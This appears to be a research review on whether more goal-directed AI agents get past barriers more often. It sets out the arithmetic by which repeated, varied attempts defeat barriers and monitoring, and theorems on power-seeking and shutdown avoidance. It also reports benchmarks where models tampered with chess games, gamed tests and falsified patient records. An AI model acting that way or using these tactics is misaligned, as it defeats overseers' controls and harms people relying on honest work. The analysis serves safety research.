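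Some of the preferences bear on control. Larger models were less favourable towards futures in which their own preferences had changed, and more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion. Mazeika and colleagues note that the results do not show that models of the time actively resisted changes to their values.

The trend towards consistency is large, but nearly all the evidence consists of models' answers to questions. A larger model may simply have learned more about which outcomes people consider better, and could then rank them consistently without doing anything to bring them about. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences resembled one another more, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. As the coherence arguments showed, consistent preferences are compatible with behaviour that nobody would call goal-seeking.

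Models that can rank outcomes do not necessarily make much use of the freedom to choose their own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 175 people in a game where players choose which of six potions to learn to brew. People explored the potions gradually and in different ways. Most of the models either kept repeating one recipe they had found or performed surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were similar. A further test with GPT-5.4 led to the same conclusion.

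The game measures which goals a model chooses for itself, not how hard it pursues them. Repeating a solved recipe could also be a sensible response to the task, since nobody told the players that they would be tested on all the potions at the end. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that more capable models automatically develop ambitious projects of their own.

### Consistent mistakes and random mistakes

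If larger models pursue goals more coherently, one might expect their mistakes to become more systematic too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running each model many times on the same task and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

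Suppose that three agents each have to order 20 chairs, and each does so four times:

| Agent | Chairs ordered | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | 22, 22, 22, 22 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Small model | 21, 23, 21, 23 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Larger model | 20, 22, 20, 22 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The larger model's orders have the same variance as the small model's but are closer to the right number on average. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias is lower.

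Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, usually asking each question at least 30 times. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and the software repairs in SWE-bench. For multiple-choice answers, they used a version of the split designed for probabilities, and for software, they recorded which tests each repair passed.

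The clearest finding was that, across all these tasks, variance made up more of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in attempts longer than the median than in shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

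In the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of size on the share of error due to variance depended on difficulty. That share fell as models grew on easy general-knowledge questions, and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a long route there reliably.

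Averaging several answers reduces error-incoherence, because the average of E independent answers has the same bias as a single answer but 1/E of the variance. If the larger model in the table averaged four independent orders, its variance would fall to 0.25 and its error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except for Claude Sonnet 4.

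Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI systems to sometimes cause the equivalent of industrial accidents, and think consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning of the word. This is a good objection, because an agent that chose well 99% of the time and made random mistakes the other 1% would have an error-incoherence of 100%, yet most people would call it coherent and strongly goal-directed.

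Another reply, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion, because the main experiment groups questions by how long models reasoned about them. Comparing attempts at the same question answers part of this objection, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

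The study is also limited by its tasks, which all had clear targets. Hägele and colleagues do not think the training objectives for these tasks were seriously wrong. They worry that where an objective is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate, because better training would reduce the other sources of error but not that one. In the two-route example of reward hacking, training makes the model exploit the tests more and more consistently. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often a model will bypass a barrier when its training rewarded it for doing so.

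The findings of Mazeika et al. and Hägele et al. are compatible. Mazeika et al. pooled repeated answers before fitting a utility function, which removes much of the variation that Hägele et al. set out to measure. A larger model could easily have a clearer average preference and still make less predictable mistakes on hard tasks. Both studies are old by the standards of the field. Mazeika et al. published in February 2025, and Hägele et al. did their research that summer.

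### Keeping to a goal over a long run

An agent may start a task with the right goal and gradually lose it, which is called goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a simulated investment firm. Each agent managed a portfolio and had to either maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals called for different shares. The agent then received news stories and emails from colleagues and investors that favoured the other goal, though none directly told it to change course.

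The main drift score measures how much the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal falls under pressure. If the agent invests 80% that way without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran each test 20 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those meant to minimise emissions.

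Telling agents that the goal was their "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case, and the more capable models benefited more. With a suitable set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All the agents drifted more after spending longer on a temporary goal, even though their instructions specified when to return to the main one. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents increasingly repeated patterns in their own record as it grew.

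Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 rounds of pressure, all showed essentially no drift from the goal of maximising profits. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because Menon and colleagues changed the formula and made the instructions more explicit. But GPT-4o mini still drifted under the new conditions, so the instructions alone can't explain the newer models' improvement.

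This steadiness was fragile. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the portfolio for 30 rounds, during which it drifted, and then had a newer model take over with the full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but some identified the right goal and still did not fully pursue it. After a long temporary phase, for example, several invested new money correctly but did not sell the shares left over from the earlier goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

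In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the original instructions after 15 rounds, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept following the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched. Keeping the old goal may be closer to the tendency to continue an established pattern that Arike and colleagues described than to determined pursuit of a goal.

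Resistance to indirect pressure also poorly predicted which instructions a model would follow. When the user's message openly contradicted the goal in the system prompt, where an operator normally sets an agent's task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user, although neither had drifted under indirect pressure.

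The comparison between generations is the best evidence of change over time among these measures, because an older model was tested alongside the newer ones. It does not isolate the effect of size, since the newer models were also trained differently. Most of the evidence also comes from a single simulated firm. Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of inheriting another agent's record depended heavily on the setting.

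### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures models by their time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

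The rate depends on the tasks used to measure it. In January, METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days with an updated set of tasks and 109 days with the previous set. Growth is rapid on either estimate. Unlike most of the other evidence, the November results include models from late 2026.

As Soares argued, an agent that finishes long tasks has to keep returning to its target after setbacks. But time horizons can also grow for other reasons. Suppose an agent has the same chance f of failing in each hour of work. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then (1 − f)ᵗ. A one-hour horizon means that f is 50%, and a 27-hour horizon means that it is about 2.5%. Now suppose that the agent makes a serious mistake in an hour with probability m and recovers from it with probability r, so that

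f = m(1 − r).

An agent that made mistakes in half its hours but recovered from 95% of them could reach a 27-hour time horizon. So could an agent that never recovered but made mistakes in only 2.5% of its hours. Better recovery would be some evidence of persistence, though it also takes skill, whereas making fewer mistakes requires no change in goal-directedness. Real agents probably improve in both ways, and the time horizon alone does not show how much each contributes.

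To separate them, testers would have to measure the skills relevant to long tasks in isolation, as Everitt and colleagues did for block towers. They would also need to check what counts as success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole than when it uses automatic scoring. An agent can therefore be good at reaching the measured target but less good at doing what a user would have wanted.

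### Does the score belong to the model?

Rajcic and Søgaard would object to reading any of these numbers as the amount of goal-directedness inside a model. One problem is deciding exactly what a mouse with cheese is after. They also describe cases where the measures seem to fail. For example, if every route leads the mouse into the same black hole, a mouse that wants to reach the hole behaves no differently from one that wanders at random.

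They accept that the method of Everitt and colleagues could, in theory, handle such cases, because it accounts for what the agent is able to achieve. In the black hole case, achievable and random performance are equal, so the formula divides by zero and gives no score. That seems reasonable, since the case offers no evidence for or against goal-directedness.

Their example of two mice competing for the same cheese is harder to deal with. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may have lost interest or may be bluffing. MacDermott and colleagues' measure assumes that the rest of the environment does not respond strategically, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculation quickly becomes intractable without this assumption. This matters for AI agents because many work with people and other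 agents who respond strategically.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a goal-directed system must represent its goal. They cite research in which mouse brains tracked progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. If language models work similarly, a probe that looks for the goal could miss what guides their behaviour. They would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations and record behaviour such as persistence and sensitivity to rules, without first assuming that the agents have goals.

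Everitt and colleagues' results are some evidence that a score reflects more than the researchers' choice of model and task, because the same AI models came out ahead on several different tasks. The AI models also ranked in roughly the same order by how many measurements they took and, apart from the Gemini models, by how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower. However, all these tests involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing goal-directedness as a robust trait with predictive power would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

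Arghal and colleagues cite the objection and respond by combining behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. However, their maps do not establish what the agent's goal ultimately is.

A score that isn't objective could still be useful if it predicts how an agent will behave in a new environment. For security, the most useful thing to know would be whether agents with high scores are more likely to get past a deliberate restriction. None of these studies tested that, because their agents faced noisy measurements, maze walls and persuasive emails, but no barrier they were supposed to respect.

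## Why would a more goal-directed system get past more barriers?

When a barrier closes a route that a system would otherwise have used, the system is less likely to reach its goal. Getting past the barrier then becomes an instrumental goal, and a system that puts more of its abilities into the original goal will generally put more of them into this one too. The system needn't object to the barrier or know why it is there. But the argument depends on what else the system values, which is what theorists mostly disagree about.

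### From a goal to an attempt

Suppose an agent values reaching its goal at G and failing at 0. If it could get past a barrier, its chance of reaching the goal would rise by Δ. An attempt to get past works with probability s, and if it fails, the agent can still use whatever route the rules permit. The attempt is worthwhile for the agent if

s × Δ × G > C,

where C is everything it would give up by trying. C includes the time the attempt takes, the risk that someone notices and stops the agent, and any value the agent itself places on respecting the barrier.

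For example, suppose the goal is worth 100. The permitted route works 20% of the time, the route past the barrier would work 90% of the time, and an attempt to get past the barrier succeeds 10% of the time. The expected gain from trying is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2) × 100 = 7, so the agent will try if C is below 7. If the permitted route worked 85% of the time, the gain would be only 0.5, and the agent would try only if C were below 0.5. An agent that doesn't need the route behind a barrier has no reason to try to get past it.

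Planning makes an attempt to get past a barrier more likely to work. A system that acts from habit is stuck when its usual route closes, but a planner can compare all the routes it can think of by where they lead, including ones that the barrier's designers overlooked. It can find a gap without looking for weaknesses on purpose, because it picks the plan with the best score, and a plan that runs through a gap scores better than one that runs into the barrier. Bengio's warning that a system with an acceptable goal might adopt a harmful subgoal rests on the same reasoning.

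### Trying and succeeding

The chance that a system gets past a barrier is the product of two probabilities:

P(gets past) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries).

How often a system tries to get past a barrier without being asked is a propensity, while how often it succeeds when it tries depends mainly on capability. Goal-directedness and capability affect these two probabilities differently.

| Increase in | Chance that the system tries | Chance that it succeeds if it tries |
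|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Rises, unless respecting the barrier is part of the goal | Rises up to the limit of the system's ability, because it makes more attempts and takes more care over them |
| Capability | May rise or fall, because the system notices more openings but also finds more permitted routes | Rises |

Two agents can get past barriers at the same rate for very different reasons. One might try to get past a barrier in 2% of the tasks where it meets one, and succeed in half of those attempts. Another might try in 40% of such tasks and succeed in 2.5% of its attempts. Both get past the barrier 1% of the time. But if a better model lets each agent succeed in half of its attempts, the first agent's rate stays at 1% and the second's rises to 20%. Failed attempts are worth recording because they may be the only early sign of an agent that tries often.

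### The arithmetic of persistence

If an agent makes n independent attempts, each with probability s of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With s at 0.5%, persistence makes an enormous difference:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 500 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

An agent that keeps trying can get past a barrier even though it is no more skilled at its five-hundredth attempt than at its first. A barrier that stops 99.5% of attempts may be good enough against a person who gives up after ten, but it offers little protection against software that can make hundreds.

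These figures depend on the attempts being independent, and usually they aren't. If an agent repeats the same action and the barrier responds in the same way every time, 500 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Attempts are also related because they all face the same barrier. Suppose that one barrier in ten has a flaw the agent could find, with a 5% chance per attempt, and that the other nine have none. A single attempt against a random barrier still succeeds 0.5% of the time. With ten attempts, the agent gets past the barrier about 4% of the time, which is close to the figure in the table, but with 500 it does so only 10% of the time instead of 92%. By then it has almost certainly found the flaw if there is one, and more attempts won't help if there isn't.

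Changing the method between attempts can make persistence more effective than the table suggests. If exactly one of 200 possible routes works, an agent that picks from all 200 at random each time has a 39% chance of success within 100 attempts, compared with 50% for an agent that never repeats a route. Within 200 attempts, the chances are 63% and 100%. An agent that looks for another way to get the library after a download is refused has this kind of advantage over one that only retries the download.

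Monitoring works in the other direction, because each failure gives people an opportunity to step in. Return to independent attempts with a 0.5% chance of success, and suppose that each failed attempt has a 2% chance of getting the agent stopped. Its chance of ever succeeding is then

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.02) ≈ 20%,

even with no limit on the number of attempts. If each failure has a 10% chance of getting the agent stopped, its chance of success falls below 5%. Noticing one failure in ten is a modest standard for a monitoring system, but it removes most of the advantage of persistence.

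It is safer to assume that attempts are independent across organisations than within one. If 500 companies with separately built barriers each run an agent that makes a single attempt, there is a 92% chance that at least one agent gets through. An organisation that looks only at its own records would probably conclude that its agents never get past barriers.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Developers who discover an unwanted route to a system's goal often respond by forbidding it. A system that ranks its options by how well they serve its goal will then take the next best one, which is often very similar to the forbidden one. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

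Imagine an agent whose job is to raise a shop's customer ratings. It offers refunds to customers who leave five stars. When the owner forbids refunds, it offers vouchers, and when the owner forbids vouchers, it offers loyalty points. The replacements are similar because they all work by paying customers to change their ratings. Suppose refunds would score 80, vouchers 79 and loyalty points 78, while improving the service would score 60. The agent will improve the service only when the owner has forbidden every form of payment that scores above 60. A more capable agent can think of more ways to pay customers, and a more goal-directed one is less likely to settle for an honest method that scores lower.

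The problem is worst for lists of forbidden actions. A single rule against giving customers anything of value in exchange for a rating would have covered all three schemes. Permissions that allow only named actions avoid some of this difficulty because they block even the routes nobody thought of, but they can still fail if the permitted actions combine in unforeseen ways. Forbidding a route works well when the next best option is acceptable, as it would be if no form of payment scored above 60.

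### Counting outcomes

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If this is right, people can predict that a system will resist certain barriers, above all being switched off, without knowing its final goal.

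The best-known mathematical support is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The basic idea is to count outcomes. Suppose one choice leads to a single outcome, such as permanent shutdown, and another lets the agent pick any of three outcomes. The rewards of all four outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that the second choice offers the best outcome is 3/4. If the second choice offers n outcomes, the probability is n/(n + 1).

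Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, which are models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each one. The power of a state x is

POWER(x, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(x, γ) − R(x)].

Here V*(x, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from x, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The formula subtracts R(x), the reward for being in x at the start, because the agent can't influence it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. If rewards are uniformly random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to another state has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the higher of two random draws.

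Turner and colleagues' theorems don't require rewards to be drawn from a uniform distribution. For any set of rewards, they consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. They count a choice as optimal for "most" reward functions if at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the alternative. They prove that an agent will tend, in this sense, to head for the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one and neither overlaps with the agent's remaining options. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for most reward functions if the agent could instead settle in at least two other states.

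Earlier work considered a small example in which an agent can stay in shutdown or in any of three other states, and showed that at least half of the ways of shuffling rewards among the states favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this to at least three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, where a surviving player can reach thousands of outcomes, perhaps only one reward function in a million favours dying immediately.

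The shutdown theorem has demanding conditions: there are finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it follows an optimal policy for its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the optimality requirement. Their result needs only a retargetable decision procedure, meaning that changing its target can change its choice and that more such changes lead towards the larger set than away from it.

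Keeping options open isn't always dangerous. Turner and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, a robot crossing a room should avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

The counting argument is also much weaker for narrow barriers than for shutdown. If an agent could reach ten outcomes and a barrier closes one of them, only one in ten random goals would give the agent a reason to get past the barrier. Shutdown closes all the outcomes at once. In practice, though, agents don't meet barriers at random. An agent usually runs into a network block because its task took it there, which makes the blocked connection more likely to have been useful.

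### Do the theorems apply to trained agents?

Developers train agents towards particular goals, so a result about random goals may have little bearing on them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to address this by considering all the goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. In CoinRun, for example, these goals include reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level.

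The agent then faces a new situation where it can either shut down or continue. Training never covered the states the agent can reach from there, so it doesn't limit how the agent values them. Suppose a goal compatible with training makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of another state the agent could keep returning to gives a new goal that fits the training data equally well but favours continuing. If there are n suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that favour continuing, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour continuing. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

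The proof depends on how much weight the agent gives future reward (its discount factor, γ), because the agent collects the value of shutdown once but can collect the value of another state repeatedly. If the agent can reach the other state one step later than shutdown and then stay there, the swap works only when γ is above 0.5. If getting there takes ten steps longer, γ has to be above about 0.84.

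Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent has learned a goal, that no rewards are negative, and that the new situation is so different that no state from training can be reached from it. They also assume that training selects a goal at random from those compatible with it. This last assumption is the weakest, for the same reason that counting possible schemers was little help in predicting which goal a model would learn. An agent trained to accept shutdown in a thousand varied situations will probably accept it in the next one too, even though countless goals that fit its training would lead it to refuse.

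### Useful to have or worth pursuing?

Bostrom's thesis rests on the inference that if something would help an agent, the agent is likely to pursue it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the effort to him. Whether an agent pursues something depends on what it would have to give up, its chance of success and its alternatives.

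Gallow tests the thesis with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are random. In any single decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the three-in-four result, because Gallow is comparing two acts with no further choices to come. When he allows sequences of choices, a similar bias appears. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait and choose one of nine others tomorrow. Other things being equal, today's prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait.

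He finds that Sia is biased towards choices that may give her more choices later, towards acts with more predictable results and, in many decisions, towards keeping her present desires. None of these is the same as self-preservation. For example, the bias towards later choices makes Sia more likely to play Russian roulette if she would face the same choice again after surviving, even when she could end the game safely instead. The bias towards predictable results may even favour leaving barriers alone, since an agent that tries to get past one often can't tell what will happen next.

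The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. If the extra freedom extends in every direction, as it might with money or computing power, the agent is almost certain to choose the first position and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

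However, Tarsney also proves that many options can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other three does better with the first option, which guarantees a good result, than with the second, which gives a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome does better with the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. We therefore can't say which option offers more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

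Most barriers probably involve trade-offs of this kind. An agent that gets past one opens a route but may lose its users' trust or its access to other tools. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. It may predict little about agents in a world much like ours, where even the most powerful have to deal with others, and coding agents are clearly in that position.

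In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) argues that the shutdown theorems don't establish what they seem to. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Then either people can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its states are all much the same, in which case counting states isn't a good way to predict what an agent would do.

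Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a real agent by shuffling its goals. Someone might value helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become one. Adding more crimes to the list of options increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making the person any more likely to commit one.

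This is a strong objection to treating the fractions as probabilities. Thorstad's case for optimism is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. But a model's answer to a question is limited evidence about what it will do during a task, and the models in Jose and Stastny's experiments became misaligned in ways their stated opinions didn't predict.

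Much of Thorstad's paper is about whether AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and he reasonably demands a strong argument for that claim. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions to support catastrophic conclusions about shutdown. Getting past a network restriction to finish a task takes much less ambition, so these objections largely don't affect the more modest claim that a more goal-directed system would get past more barriers. Thorstad's most relevant point is that agents have several goals at once. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

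Some philosophers question the foundations of the instrumental convergence thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent could let people retrain it without being irrational. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin doubts that existing accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal can support the dangerous versions of the thesis.

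*The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the law of interrupting AI agents, summarises three theorems that Elliott Thornley proved about agents whose preferences meet some seemingly modest conditions. Such agents will often try to stop people pressing a shutdown button, or in some cases try to get it pressed, even when they have to give up something they value to do so. An agent that expects to do slightly better by staying on has a reason to prevent the button being pressed, and one that expects to do slightly better by being off has a reason to press it. Thornley also showed that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button. In practice, this matters only if interfering with the button requires less than the agent is willing to give up.

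### What competence over many steps implies

An agent can plan a route around a barrier only if it can predict where the route leads. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, in the sense that one could estimate from its policy how likely each action is to lead to each result.

The proof works by giving the agent carefully chosen goals. To find out how likely the agent thinks an action is to open a door, we ask it to take the action 100 times and let it choose between two targets, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. If k is 10 and the agent chooses the higher target, it is acting as though the door opens more than about 10% of the time. Raising k until the agent switches to the lower target gives an estimate. If it switches at around 30,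 it is treating the chance as about 30%. The estimates become more accurate as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals.

The result doesn't apply to agents that consider only the immediate effect of each action, since they can choose well without knowing what follows. It also assumes a finite, fully observable environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and no coding agent works under these conditions.

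Still, the theorem gives a reason to expect goal-directedness and capability to be hard to separate. Training an agent to achieve many different long-term goals also teaches it how its environment works, which may include the permissions and monitoring that limit it. This knowledge makes an attempt to get past those barriers more likely to succeed, but it doesn't make the agent try, and an agent can also use it to stay well within the rules.

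### When the inference fails

If respecting a barrier is part of an agent's goal, greater goal-directedness should make it more careful about the barrier. Respect adds to C, the downside of trying, in the earlier inequality. But a large enough expected gain can outweigh a finite amount of respect. An agent that values respect at 50 won't try for an expected gain of 7. If the goal is worth 10,000 instead of 100, the expected gain rises to 700, and the agent will try.

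Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, therefore look for agents for which blocking a shutdown instruction is always worse than some alternative. They argue that evading shutdown should count as infinitely worse than any loss on the task, so that no task could justify it. If the rule were extended to give infinite weight to avoiding even accidental breaches, an agent might refuse any useful action that carried a one-in-a-billion risk of one.

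The inference is also weaker for short-term or limited goals. Gallow points out that if Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or improving her own mind would just delay the milk. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise bases its argument about power-seeking on misaligned goals with a broad scope. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting how far ahead a system can plan, to make it less able to form complex and dangerous plans.

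However, a limited goal still gives a system reason to get past an obstacle directly in its way, even though it removes most of the reason to gather power for later. If Sia wants only milk and the shop is shut, she still has reason to go in through an unlocked back door if that would get the milk sooner.

Sometimes circumventing a barrier isn't worth the effort or risk, because the barrier is strong, the permitted route is nearly as good, or the agent expects people to notice. This last deterrent depends on what the agent believes. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a misaligned system would behave as people prefer only while it expected supervisors to penalise it for doing otherwise. An agent that respects a barrier for its own sake and one that only expects to get caught may behave identically in testing, then differently once the second agent concludes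 that nobody is watching.

Finally, a system may be too inconsistent to carry out a plan. If getting past a barrier takes 20 steps and the agent performs each one correctly 95% of the time, it completes the whole plan about 36% of the time. At 80% per step, that falls to about 1.2%. The kind of variability that Hägele and colleagues measured could protect people in this way. But the protection isn't very reliable, because even at 80% per step, the agent would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 60 independent attempts. An erratic agent might also get past a barrier by accident if a single action is enough to defeat it.

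## What do experiments show when a barrier blocks a model's task?

Several teams have tested what models do when they can't fully reach an assigned goal without breaking a rule. Most of these tests make the rule easy to break, so the violation rate mainly reflects how often a model tries to break it. Rates range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, on how strongly its instructions emphasize finishing the task, and often even more on where the rule appears and how clear it is.

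### Goals that the rules put out of reach

In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues had language models play chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. Some models tampered with the game, especially when told in the prompt that normal play could not win. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 attempted tampering in 74% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 8%. Both are reasoning models trained partly through reinforcement learning, so that alone can't explain the gap. Bondarenko and colleagues also counted some unexpected moves as cheating because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues object that such moves may simply have been bad, but this doesn't affect the two tampering figures.

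In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to reject 7. In the main experiments, they instructed models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any model that passed every test had broken its instructions.

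Zhong and colleagues gave eight models 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. Each task had two versions, one with a single wrong test and one with contradictory tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong test.

On SWE-bench, models cheated more when the original task was easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut may require some understanding of the program. If so, models cheat less on the harder tasks partly because they are unable to.

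### Pressure and persistence

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a role, ethical, legal or safety constraints, and a performance target that conflicted with those constraints. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database met the medical criteria. MiniMax-M2.7 falsified the records of the other 25 and described this as correcting errors.

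Each of the 40 scenarios had two versions of the instructions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only mentioned what depended on it. The results, updated in 2026, cover 12 models. A panel of AI judges decided which runs contained intentional violations. Claude Opus 4.7 had none in 80 runs, while xAI's Grok 4.20 had them in 62.8% of its runs. Nine of the 12 models had violations in at least 25% of their runs.

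Ordering the agent to reach the target made little difference. Across 473 pairs of valid runs, agents broke the constraints in 34% of runs with an order and 29% of runs without one. Both versions mention the target, so the benchmark doesn't test how agents behave without one. The setting sometimes mattered far more than the wording. Models broke the constraints in 66.7% of runs when the task was to prepare a journal article, but in only 4.5% when it was to prepare an application to renew a research grant, although the work was almost the same.

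*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on goal-directedness because it gave agents the same tasks with and without added persistence. Its 97 scenarios involve ordinary work in seven fictional organisations, such as processing a batch of payments when one lacks a required approval and nobody is available to grant it. An agent that follows the rule can still do most of the job and report what remains.

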